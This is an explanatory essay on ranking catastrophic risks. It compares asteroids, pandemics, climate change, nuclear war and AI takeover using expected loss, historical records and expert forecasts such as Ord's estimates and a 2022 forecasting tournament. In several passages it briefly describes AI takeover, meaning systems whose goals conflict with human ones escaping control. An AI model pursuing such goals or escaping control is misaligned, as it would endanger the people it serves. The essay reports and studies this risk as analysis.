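# Ranking Catastrophic Risks: Probability, Urgency and the Opportunity Cost of Speculative Threats

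## What is being ranked, and the dispute over it

Governments and charitable foundations compare large-scale threats to decide which to work on. A ministry with a fixed budget might have to divide it among pandemics, war, climate change and the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) causes human extinction. Pandemics and wars have long records of deaths, and climate change has measurements and tested models. Extinction caused by AI has never happened, and the people who study it disagree about how likely it is. Money spent on one threat cannot be spent on the others, so the ministry ranks them even if it never writes the ranking down.

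U.S. law now requires a version of this exercise. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of December 2022 directs the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA, the federal disaster agency, to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk with officials responsible for health, defence, energy, diplomacy and space, and to report to Congress every ten years. Homeland Security turned to RAND, a research organisation, for the analysis. The resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), describes the worst consequences, the likelihood and the quality of the evidence for each of six threats (AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes). Its summary lists these criteria separately and gives no overall score. A threat can rate high on one criterion and low on another, and much of the dispute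 over priorities is about which criterion should count.

### Existential risk, catastrophe and expected loss

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its usual meaning in *Existential Risks* (2002), where he applied it to outcomes that would end intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A collapse from which the survivors never rebuild would count, and so might a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. Congress chose a narrower meaning in the U.S. Code, which counts only extinction. Philosophers still argue over the wording, and Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks among other things whether the loss should be one of potential or of expected value.

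A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm across the world from which humanity could recover. The difficulty is deciding how much harm is enough to qualify. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the research, cites one proposal of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another of the deaths of a tenth of the world's population. The 1918 influenza killed between 17 million and 100 million people, or 1 to 5% of the world's population, so it met the first threshold but fell well short of the second.

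The order of the whole list can change depending on whether the ministry means to rank risks of global catastrophe or risks of extinction. Pandemics and nuclear war belong near the top of any list of global catastrophes, but they seem much less likely to cause extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work showing how a natural pandemic could by itself cause human extinction, and considers nuclear war unlikely to do so directly.

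The simplest way to put unlike threats on one scale is expected loss, the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. Suppose some disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 100 million people. Its expected loss is

0.0001 × 100,000,000 = 10,000 deaths a year.

A disease that reliably kills 10,000 people every year has the same expected loss as the disaster, but the two would feel very different to a minister. The disease produces patients and grieving families every week, while a government could ignore the disaster for a century with a 99% chance that it would not happen.

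Asteroids are a real case of this kind. In *The Big One*, Parson (2007) reported an expected toll of 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year, almost all of it from the largest and rarest impacts, although hardly anyone has ever died this way. That figure is now out of date because astronomers have since worked out the paths of about 95% of asteroids more than a kilometre across. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate of about 1 in 120,000 for the chance that one of that size will strike in the coming century.

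In these comparisons, "probability" means the best estimate given present knowledge, which is why the asteroid estimate fell as people learned more. Bostrom gives the example of the first atomic bomb test. Beforehand, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but in Bostrom's view the test still carried an existential risk at the time, because the people deciding could not yet rule that outcome out.

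Expected loss measures the size of a problem, but not how much a given sum of money would do about it. A funder also needs to consider opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of the money, time or attention spent. If a foundation spends a million dollars on telescopes, the opportunity cost is whatever the best rival grant would have achieved, perhaps vaccinating children. Parson points out that a catastrophic risk might still deserve no spending on prevention if no available measure can make it less likely. Supervolcanoes are close to being such a risk. The largest eruptions happen about once in 15,000 years, far more often than the largest asteroid impacts, and Willis and colleagues found no credible way to stop one, though warnings and evacuations could still save lives.

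### Four meanings of "speculative"

People who doubt that AI could end humanity often call the threat speculative. The word can mean that an event lies far in the future, that it is improbable, that the evidence about it is poor, or that nothing like it has happened before, and writers on the subject easily switch between these meanings. PreventionWeb's *Four new horsemen of an apocalypse* groups solar flares, supervolcanoes, very deadly pandemics and misaligned AI (systems whose goals conflict with human ones) together because, it says, such catastrophes "have not yet occurred" and the literature on them is therefore "more speculative". But supervolcanoes have erupted before, including Toba in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago, and geologists can estimate how often they erupt, while nobody has a comparable record for misaligned AI.

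The table compares five threats on each property, mostly using evidence collected by Willis and colleagues and by ÓhÉigeartaigh. "AI takeover" means that people lose control of an AI system with superhuman planning ability, which then acts without regard for human survival.

| Threat | Distant in time? | Improbable? | Poorly evidenced? | Without precedent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact of an asteroid about 3 km across | No set date | Yes: about once in 10 million years | No: craters and telescope surveys | No, though none in recorded history |
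| Nuclear war | No: the weapons exist | Disputed: from negligible to over 80% this century | Partly: direct effects well understood, climate effects less so | Partly: two bombs in 1945, never an exchange |
| Natural pandemic | No | Not as a global catastrophe; very much so as a sole cause of extinction | No | No |
| Warming above 4°C | Mostly: a matter of later decades | Yes: under 1% | Partly: good near-term forecasts, uncertain tipping points | Yes, for human civilisation |
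| AI takeover | Disputed: years, decades or never | Disputed | Yes | Yes |

The asteroid impact is by far the least likely of the five in any given year, and its probability is the one scientists can calculate best. So anyone who objects to work on AI takeover because it is improbable ought to object at least as strongly to asteroid telescopes. Someone who accepts the study of asteroids but not of AI takeover is probably objecting to the evidence for AI takeover rather than to its probability.

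Nuclear war is hard to place for another reason, which is that whether it starts depends on what leaders decide, unlike an asteroid's path, which follows from physics. The danger can change within days. About 12,500 warheads existed in 2023, and the effects of blast and radiation are well known, but the probability estimates that Willis and colleagues found cover most of the possible range.

The evidence on climate change is strong for lower levels of warming but thins out beyond 4°C. Willis and colleagues call a rise of 2°C likely, and catastrophic for some localities and regions though not for the world as a whole. At the speculative end, ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a model in which low-lying cloud breaks up at very high concentrations of carbon dioxide, adding a further 8°C, though the modellers stress how uncertain this is. The date of such late warming is also a misleading guide to its urgency,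 because the emissions that would cause it come earlier.

Pandemics divide in a similar way. Willis and colleagues see strong evidence that natural pandemics will become more frequent, but little evidence for judging the risk of a laboratory accident or a deliberately engineered germ. An engineered pandemic therefore belongs much closer to AI takeover than to influenza, even though the same health ministry would have to respond to either outbreak.

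AI takeover is the only one of the five with a plain "yes" under both evidence and precedent. Willis and colleagues found little empirical evidence about how likely or how harmful an AI catastrophe would be, and little rigorous modelling to use instead. Researchers themselves disagree about timing and probability. A growing number of leading figures think that artificial general intelligence, a system able to match people across most kinds of mental work, could arrive within decades or even years, while many others consider extinction highly unlikely. The poor evidence is compatible with both a high probability and a very low one.

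"Speculative" is therefore most useful as a description of the evidence for a threat. A speculative threat is one whose probability rests mainly on argument and judgement, because there is no record of such events. Its opposite is a well-evidenced problem, whose frequency or harm researchers can estimate from records or tested models. A rare threat is not speculative if past events have left traces that researchers can count.

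### How catastrophes came to share a list

For most of the twentieth century, scientists raised the alarm about one danger at a time. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, trace these warnings from Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein, who warned in 1955 that war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, through Rachel Carson on pesticides, to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who in 1983 publicised the theory that soot from burning cities could cause a "nuclear winter". Geologists were slower to accept that sudden global disasters could happen. They began to give up the idea that mass extinctions were an illusion produced by gaps in the fossil record only after 1980, when Luis and Walter Alvarez proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs.

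In a 2002 paper, Bostrom listed eleven ways intelligent life on Earth might suddenly end, in rough order of probability, and offered the ranking as a starting point for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first and nuclear war second. Badly programmed superintelligence was fourth, one place above engineered disease. Natural disease was ninth, asteroids tenth and runaway warming last. Bostrom thought it misguided to put the total chance of existential disaster below 25%, and called this a subjective opinion.

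The astronomer Martin Rees reached a general readership a year later with *Our Final Century*. In an accompanying article, *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, Rees (2003) argued that new biological and computer technologies could give ordinary individuals destructive power previously held only by the leaders of nuclear states. Tickell (2003), in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, quotes the book's best-known estimate, which gives "our present civilisation" no better than even odds of lasting the century. The book's subtitle turned this into a 50-50 threat to "humanity's survival", confusing a catastrophe with extinction. Beard and Torres credit the estimate with drawing attention to the subject but think it has little scientific value.

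In *Catastrophe* (2004), the American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner applied cost-benefit analysis to asteroids, climate change, bioterrorism and a hypothetical particle accelerator accident. One of his tools, which Parson explains in a review, divides yearly spending against a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause, giving the probability that the spending implies. If each life is valued at $2 million, an asteroid that killed 1.5 billion people would cause a loss of $3 quadrillion. The world was then spending about $4 million a year on asteroids, which implied a yearly chance of roughly 1 in 800 million. Astronomers put the chance at about 1 in 250,000, so Posner concluded that the world should spend more. Parson found that conclusion persuasive but the method weak, because the ratio leaves out how much extra spending would reduce the danger.

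Posner's book set aside natural pandemics as too small to count as catastrophes, and superintelligent machines as needing decades of further science. Two years earlier, Bostrom had placed those machines fourth. Both were careful and had much the same literature available, but they disagreed about which risks belonged on the list and in what order.

The field grew from about 2009 alongside effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers where they do the most good, and longtermism, the view that the lives of future generations carry great moral weight. In *The Precipice* (2020), the best-known work of that period, Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six, with more than half of that risk coming from AI.

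### The two positions

People who favor heavy spending on speculative threats start from the size and permanence of the loss. Societies learned to manage fires, floods and epidemics by living through them many times, but Bostrom argues that trial and error cannot work against a disaster that leaves nobody to learn from it. The threats without a record come mostly from recent technology, so the long survival of the species is little evidence of how dangerous they are. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. Because so much would be lost, Bostrom holds that even a probability of around 1% would justify very serious attention. The subject had received surprisingly little systematic work when Bostrom wrote.

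The case for putting present problems first starts with people who are already being harmed. Critics whose work ÓhÉigeartaigh reviews contend that focusing on humanity as a whole, or on hypothetical future lives, ignores or may distract from catastrophes now happening to living people, especially indigenous and marginalised peoples. Deaths from disease, war and heat are recorded, so a funder can find out whether its money helped, but no one can check in the same way whether a grant made AI takeover less likely. Some of these critics add that the threat of extinction could be used to excuse pre-emptive war or authoritarian rule. Work on present dangers can also help protect the future, since a world that copes well with its epidemics, wars and climate will have more resources and better institutions for dealing with later threats.

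## Probabilities taken from records and models

If an event has happened several times over a long period and conditions have not changed much, its past rate is a reasonable guide to its future rate. Where the record is short, researchers can extend it with a model, provided the model has been checked against past events. Both methods become weaker as one moves from asteroids to pandemics, climate change and nuclear war, and for all four the evidence covers only events far less severe than human extinction. For more severe events, people rely on argument, expert opinion and forecasting tournaments.

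### Asteroids

Craters on the Earth and the Moon show that large bodies have hit both throughout their history, but erosion and the oceans have hidden most of the Earth's own craters. Astronomers therefore also count the asteroids that are still in orbit. Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, did this for asteroids more than 140 metres across, which are big enough to devastate a region. They generated 5 million simulated asteroids with the same mix of orbits as the real population and followed each one for 150 years. Three hit the Earth, which gives each asteroid a yearly chance of

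3 ÷ (5,000,000 × 150) = 4 in a billion.

There are about 22,800 real asteroids of this size, so one should hit the Earth roughly every 11,000 years.

The estimate is based on only three hits, so one more or fewer would have moved the yearly probability from 9 in 100,000 to 12 or 6 in 100,000. The calculation was a one-semester project for six undergraduates. *NEOMOD 3* (2024), a more detailed model of the asteroid population, gives 4 to 5 in 100,000. These differences are modest for estimates of catastrophic risk. Nugent and colleagues list eight estimates going back to 1941, and all but one lie between 1 and 10 in 100,000. Astronomers found thousands of new asteroids over those decades without changing the estimate much, so they probably haven't missed a large population on unusual orbits, except possibly objects from outside the solar system.

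Sky surveys also let astronomers check asteroids one by one. According to *NEOMOD 3*, asteroids more than a kilometre across hit the Earth about 1.6 times per million years, which is a chance of about 1 in 6,200 per century. But NASA has found 874 of them and estimates that only about 50 remain undiscovered, and no known asteroid has a meaningful chance of hitting the Earth. If only the undiscovered 5% still pose a risk, the chance of an impact in the coming century falls to about 1 in 115,000, very close to the estimate that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites.

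Surveys have done less to reduce the risk from smaller asteroids. In February 2026 a NASA official said the agency had located only about 40% of those over 140 metres (The Washington Times, 2026). A newly found asteroid can look dangerous for a few weeks, as 2024 YR4 did, until further observations determine its path more precisely.

The harm an asteroid impact would do is much less certain than how often impacts happen. An asteroid 150 metres across could fall in the ocean and kill nobody, while a slightly larger one over a crowded region might affect a million people. Nobody has ever observed an impact big enough to darken the sky worldwide, so researchers have to estimate its effects from old craters, volcanic eruptions and nuclear tests. Even for asteroids, estimates of the worst cases depend on models that nobody has been able to test directly.

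### Pandemics and the chance per century

The Lancet Commission on Investing in Health, a group of health economists and other experts, has estimated the chance of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, meaning one that kills more than 25 million people. *Halving premature deaths by 2050 is within reach, says Lancet study* (Joi, 2024) reports the estimates as 23% within ten years and 48% within twenty-five. Both figures correspond to the same yearly risk.

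To see why, suppose the chance of a pandemic in any one year is p. The chance of getting through that year without one is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n years in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one pandemic in n years is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

The commission's figures of a 23% chance of a pandemic in ten years and 48% in twenty-five both imply a chance of about 2.6% a year. The chance of no pandemic in ten years is 77%, and the tenth root of 0.77 is 0.974, which is the chance of none in a single year. The twenty-fifth root of 0.52 is also 0.974. At that rate, the chance of a pandemic over a century is 93%. Multiplying 2.6% by 100 would give 260%, which is impossible, but multiplication is accurate enough for something as rare as an asteroid impact.

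The formula assumes that p stays the same from year to year, but for pandemics it changes. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) covers 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, of which 182 had a known duration and death toll. The data stop in 1945 because vaccines and effective treatments ended many later epidemics early. Over the period studied, the number of new epidemics per year varied ninefold. An epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza, measured by the share of the world's population killed per year, had about a 1.1% chance of occurring each year around 1918. At the rate of new outbreaks between 2000 and 2019, that chance is 0.25%, or once in 400 years. The researchers warn that environmental change could triple the rate of new outbreaks within decades, which would shorten the interval to 127 years.

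Marani and colleagues also gave a widely quoted 38% chance of living through a pandemic like COVID-19. That figure covers a lifetime of 100 years and a pandemic about eight times as deadly as the official COVID-19 toll at the time, which is what they assumed would have happened without lockdowns and quarantine. They expect such a pandemic every 209 years. For a pandemic with the officially recorded death rate, they give an interval of 59 years, or about an 82% chance over a century. The Lancet figures imply an interval of 39 years. One estimate counts total deaths and the other deaths per year, and the commission used disaster modelling instead of a count of old epidemics. The two intervals are still within a factor of two of each other, which is fairly good evidence that another pandemic of this size is likely within a lifetime.

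The record is much less helpful about pandemics worse than any in it. Marani and colleagues found that the probability of an epidemic falls slowly as its intensity rises. At the severe end of their curve, an epidemic ten times as intense is about one-fifth as likely. If it also kills ten times as many people, it adds about twice as much to the expected loss. Each further tenfold increase doubles the contribution again, so the expected loss from pandemics depends mostly on how far one extends the curve.

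In an earlier conference abstract, Marani and colleagues extended the curve far beyond their data. They estimated that a pandemic killing most of the world's population should now occur more often than once in 12,000 years, even if a vaccine or treatment began to reach people within a year. This figure does not appear in the main text of the published paper. No epidemic in their data killed anything like that share of humanity, and the pattern may not continue, because a germ that kills most of its hosts may run out of people to infect and survivors change their behaviour. A pandemic that kills most people is therefore a speculative threat, unlike an influenza-sized one, which is well evidenced, even though the same curve can be used to estimate the probability of both.

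### Climate change

Climate scientists calculate the probability of catastrophic warming from three estimates: how much greenhouse gas people will emit, how strongly the climate will respond, and how much damage the warming will do. They can't calculate it from past cases because there are none in which an industrial civilisation caused rapid global warming.

Future emissions depend on politics and technology. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reported that the world was then on course for 2.1 to 3.9°C of warming by 2100. If governments fully carried out their pledges for 2030, the central estimate would be 2.4°C, and meeting all their long-term targets would lower it to 2.1°C.

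The second estimate is called climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubles. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, gives a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. Kemp and colleagues put the chance that it exceeds 4.5°C at 18%. Each doubling adds about the same amount of warming, so if S is the sensitivity and C the concentration of carbon dioxide in parts per million,

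eventual warming ≈ S × log₂(C ÷ 280),

where 280 is the level before industrialisation. If the world held carbon dioxide at 450 parts per million, a sensitivity of 3°C would mean about 2°C of warming, and a sensitivity of 4.5°C would mean about 3°C. The same emissions policy could therefore lead to quite different worlds. The full warming takes centuries to arrive, though, which is one reason why an 18% chance of high sensitivity is compatible with the much lower chance, under 1%, that Willis and colleagues give for warming above 4°C.

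Damage is the least certain of the three. Kemp and colleagues note that the IPCC found few estimates of the total global harm from warming of 3°C or more. Some effects are fairly easy to project. With fairly high emissions and population growth, about 2 billion people would live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by around 2070, compared with 30 million today. It is much harder to say whether those people would adapt, move or fight, and how the rest of the world would respond.

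*Climate Endgame* started a dispute over how much attention the worst cases of climate change deserve. Kemp and colleagues argued that researchers had neglected them. An analysis of the wording of IPCC reports had found that warming of 3°C and above received less coverage than its likelihood justified. Kemp and colleagues also argued that climate change might cause a catastrophe indirectly, by contributing to wars, making food and financial systems fail together, or leaving societies too weak to recover from another disaster. They wanted researchers to study how warming might kill a quarter of humanity or even cause extinction, but gave no probability for either.

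Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that researchers should study catastrophic climate outcomes but denied that they were neglected. They thought the IPCC and the public debate already gave too much weight to catastrophic scenarios, such as RCP8.5, a pathway with very high emissions. Kemp and colleagues had said that RCP8.5 was the closest match to total emissions so far, but accepted that cheap renewable energy might change that. In their *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022), they called catastrophic climate risks "neglected, plausible, and safe to study". The word "safe" was a response to the worry that such research could make climate change seem unsolvable and so discourage people from acting, a worry also raised by Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022) in *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*.

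Both sides may be right about neglect, because they are counting different kinds of research. Scientists can run a high-emissions scenario through hundreds of models of temperature or rainfall and still rarely study what would happen to governments and food supplies. The lack of research on those effects is what matters for ranking extreme warming, and using RCP8.5 less often would not fix it. Given the physics, warming well above 3°C is a real though shrinking possibility, but the link between such warming and the death of a quarter of humanity is speculative.

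### War, near misses and nuclear winter

The long record of wars looks rather like the record of epidemics. The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson, who sorted wars by death toll in the first half of the twentieth century, found many small ones, a few enormous ones and no typical size. In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), Aaron Clauset examined 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He calculated that the absence of very large wars since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before statistics alone could distinguish progress from luck. Even the Second World War killed only about 3% of the people then alive, so this record, too, contains nothing close to extinction.

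No war between two nuclear-armed states has become a nuclear exchange, so researchers turn to near misses. In September 1983, for example, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Such cases are hard to turn into a probability because nobody can say how close each came to war. They show that war could have started by mistake, but also that somebody or something stopped it each time.

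The engineer Martin Hellman tried to put numbers on this in *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008). Hellman estimated that a crisis like the one over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 has about a 2% chance of occurring each year. For the chance that such a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, Hellman assumed 10 to 50%, and assumed the same range for the chance that first use grows into full-scale war. Multiplying the three gives

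- 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02% a year at the low end
- 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5% a year at the high end

Over a century, that comes to between 2% and 39%. Only the first of the three numbers relies much on a historical record, and even that one depends on what counts as a similar crisis. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even", but historians can't check his estimate because the crisis happened only once.

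The decades of peace between nuclear powers don't narrow this range much. The highest estimate that Willis and colleagues found, over 80% this century, implies a risk of at least 1.6% a year. At that rate, the world would still have had a 27% chance of getting from 1945 to 2026 without a nuclear exchange. The record rules out very high rates, such as 10% a year, but a ministry that wants a single figure for nuclear war must rely largely on judgement.

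The danger such a war would pose to people far from the fighting depends mainly on nuclear winter. In theory, bombs would set cities on fire, and the fires would merge into firestorms that carry soot into the stratosphere, where rain can't wash it out. The soot would block sunlight for years, and crops would fail around the world. In climate and crop simulations from 2022, a war between the United States and Russia produces 150 million tonnes of soot, crop production falls by around 90% within a few years, and more than 5 billion people could die. For a war between India and Pakistan, the highest estimates exceed 2 billion deaths. Nearly all of these deaths would be from hunger. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) reports that even a regional war could cause thousands of further deaths by letting more ultraviolet light reach the ground.

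Researchers broadly agree that a large amount of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet, but they disagree about how much would get there. A simulation by Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, implies that only about 6% of the soot would reach the stratosphere, whereas university groups have assumed 80%. Critics point out that the Los Alamos simulation treated the smoke as dry. Moisture releases heat as it condenses, which can push smoke much higher. Large forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 provide some direct evidence that smoke can rise this high. Sunlight warmed their smoke and lifted it into the stratosphere, where it stayed for months. But cities burn differently from forests, and those fires produced at most 20,000 tonnes of soot, 1/250 of the amount in the smallest war in the 2022 simulations.

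The dispute has lasted since the 1980s, and Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, shows that scientists' positions largely match where they work. University scientists tend to expect severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories stress the uncertainties. Ross thinks the laboratories have an interest in playing the danger down, because a first strike is less useful to a country that would starve even if its attack succeeded. That interest may well be a reason to examine their work closely, but it isn't evidence about how high the soot would rise.

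The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent review requested by Congress, mostly does not take sides. The committee did no modelling of its own. It judged that scientists understand the climate fairly well but know much less about how modern cities burn, how leaders would use their weapons and how societies would cope. It also noted that the wars now considered realistic are far smaller than those in the early studies. The largest of its four scenarios involves 2,000 warheads, while the simulation with more than 5 billion deaths has 4,400 warheads on urban targets alone. A UN panel is due to report in 2027.

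Human behaviour could affect the death toll as much as the physics does. The 2022 simulations assume that countries stop trading food. In the most hopeful version, people eat the crops now fed to animals, waste nothing and share food equally across the world, which leaves enough for everyone even after the worst of the modelled wars between India and Pakistan. That much cooperation can't be relied on after a nuclear war, but some of it is plausible. Unprecedented famine is therefore a serious possibility, though a single figure such as 5 billion deaths is more precise than the evidence supports. Extinction would need still more to go wrong, since some people survive in the simulations, particularly in Australia and New Zealand.

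### What humanity's long survival rules out

There is one way to say something about extinction from a record, even though it has never happened to humans. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, started from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes gave the species a constant yearly chance μ of dying out, its chance of lasting t years would be

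e^(−μt).

"An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction" uses the 200,000 years that humans have survived to limit how high the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes could be. If that risk were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving so long would be about one in a million, so the paper treats a risk that high as practically impossible. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten, so the true risk is probably lower. Counting from the first members of the genus *Homo*, 2 million years ago, lowers this weaker limit to 1 in 870,000. The real risk may be far below these limits, which cover asteroids, volcanoes, natural diseases and even natural dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

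Only survivors can do this calculation, so humanity's long record could be luck. In the simplest model by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, correcting for this bias raises the ceiling by less than a factor of two. They assume that a species must develop science before it can study its own past. Suppose that extinction usually comes within 1,000 years and that science usually takes a million. A few lucky species would still develop science, but nearly all of them would do so early and find only a short history behind them. A species that finds 200,000 years of its own fossils is therefore unlikely to be one of these lucky species.

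The argument fails if science always takes almost 200,000 years to develop. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe. Fossils of other mammals, which do not have this survivorship problem, also suggest extinction rates below the ceiling.

The limit applies only to dangers that have stayed the same or declined over those 200,000 years, which leaves out nuclear weapons, engineered germs and AI. If the same calculation starts in 1945, it has only 81 years of survival to draw on, and the weaker limit on the risk of extinction from nuclear weapons becomes about 2.8% a year. Hardly anyone believes the risk is that high, so the limit doesn't help with ranking.

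Modern conditions can also make natural dangers worse, for instance when air travel spreads a disease. The old limit still helps in judging claims about these dangers. Anyone who claims that natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year has to explain how modern life made it at least 14 times as dangerous as all natural causes together could have been before.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that human technology probably poses a greater risk of extinction than nature does. Their example is the Cuban Missile Crisis, when Kennedy's lower estimate of the chance of nuclear war was one in three. If that was right, and if one nuclear war in a thousand would end in extinction, the risk in 1962 was more than four times their highest upper bound for natural causes. But the first figure is Kennedy's guess and the second is an assumption, and they acknowledge that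 the comparison relies "far more on speculation" for dangers of human origin.

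## Probabilities taken from expert judgement

Kennedy's odds for the missile crisis were one well-placed person's judgement, and so are many of the figures quoted for AI takeover or an engineered pandemic. Researchers have tried to improve on single guesses by asking many people the same questions, rewarding careful answers and checking earlier forecasts against events. These judgements are the best numbers available for threats without a record, but the people who gave them often disagree by a factor of ten or more.

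### Ord's estimates and how they have moved

In *The Precipice*, Ord gave personal estimates of the chance that each danger will cause an existential catastrophe within about a hundred years.

| Danger | Ord's estimate (2020) |
|---|---|
| AI whose goals conflict with human ones | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Human-made dangers that nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers, such as nanotechnology or a permanent dystopia | 1 in 50 |
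| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All other natural dangers together | 1 in 10,000 |
| Everything | 1 in 6 |

Ord asks readers to take only the order of magnitude from each figure and says that any of them could easily be three times too high or too low. That margin may be too narrow for estimates like the one in the third row, which is over thirty times the figure for nuclear war even though nobody can study the risks it covers.

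The estimates also account for the efforts Ord expects people to make against each danger, which makes them awkward for setting a budget. If a ministry saw the estimate of 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war and stopped working on the risk, it would remove part of what had kept the estimate low.

Ord reassessed four of the risks in a February 2024 lecture, *The Precipice Revisited*. Climate risk had fallen, partly because emissions were heading for a path well below RCP8.5 and partly because the IPCC had narrowed its likely range for climate sensitivity, previously 1.5 to 4.5°C. Only the first change resulted from human action, while the second meant that the danger had always been smaller than Ord thought.

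Nuclear risk had risen. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to war, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in February 2026. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had also withdrawn its support.

For pandemics and AI, Ord saw big changes but no clear overall direction. COVID-19 exposed serious weaknesses in health agencies, but it also showed that scientists could produce several vaccines within a year. In AI, the race between large companies was bad news, though governments' new interest was encouraging. Ord was also somewhat reassured by the shift to language models, which learn about human values from their training text and do not pursue goals on their own. Companies have since built agents out of these models, as Ord thought likely, so the shift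 is now less reassuring.

Ord gave no new figures, because his earlier ones were mostly rounded to the nearest factor of ten and none of the risks had changed that much. Estimates this coarse can stay the same through a European war and the arrival of ChatGPT, so they do little to show when priorities should change.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute collected estimates from 169 people in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-run questions, and 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reverses these two counts. But Hadshar, who summarised the AI forecasts for the institute, reports answers from 88 superforecasters, so they must be the group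 of 89.

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 in four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage the organisers merged these teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other, and in the fourth each team read the forecasts of other teams. Participants explained their reasoning throughout, and the organisers paid prizes for explanations that teammates found useful.

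The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts made in 2022, so for the long-run questions they asked participants to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and rewarded those who came closest. This method, called reciprocal scoring, is based on the assumption that people who work hard to find the truth will also be good at guessing what other careful people will conclude. It may also reward people for knowing the other forecasters. Superforecasters scored higher than experts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who form a small community and often discuss forecasts together.

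The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, or about 800 million people today. It counted any fall in the population to below 5,000 as extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the overall chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. The superforecasters divided the danger as follows.

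| Risk, by 2100 | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered germs | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural germs | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other non-human causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% |

Specialists were more worried than superforecasters about risks in their own fields. AI experts gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI and a 3% chance of extinction from it, with the extinction figure about eight times the superforecasters' estimate. Nuclear experts gave about a 0.5% chance of extinction from nuclear war, roughly seven times the superforecasters' estimate.

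The two groups gave almost identical estimates, about 0.004%, of the risk from asteroids and other non-human causes. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, pointed this out in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024). The agreement suggests that the experts did not exaggerate every small probability. The figure also fits the evidence from humanity's long survival, since the strictest upper limit that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived, 1 in 870,000 a year, implies a risk of no more than about 0.009% by 2100. Both groups therefore seem to use the historical record sensibly where there is one, and to disagree about risks that lack one.

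Neither group was a fair sample of its profession. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and about half of the experts dropped out before the end. Karger also recalled three superforecasters who declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong, and their absence would raise the superforecasters' median. Some of the most worried experts may have been too busy working on the risks to take part, which would lower the experts' median.

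### Why argument changed so few minds

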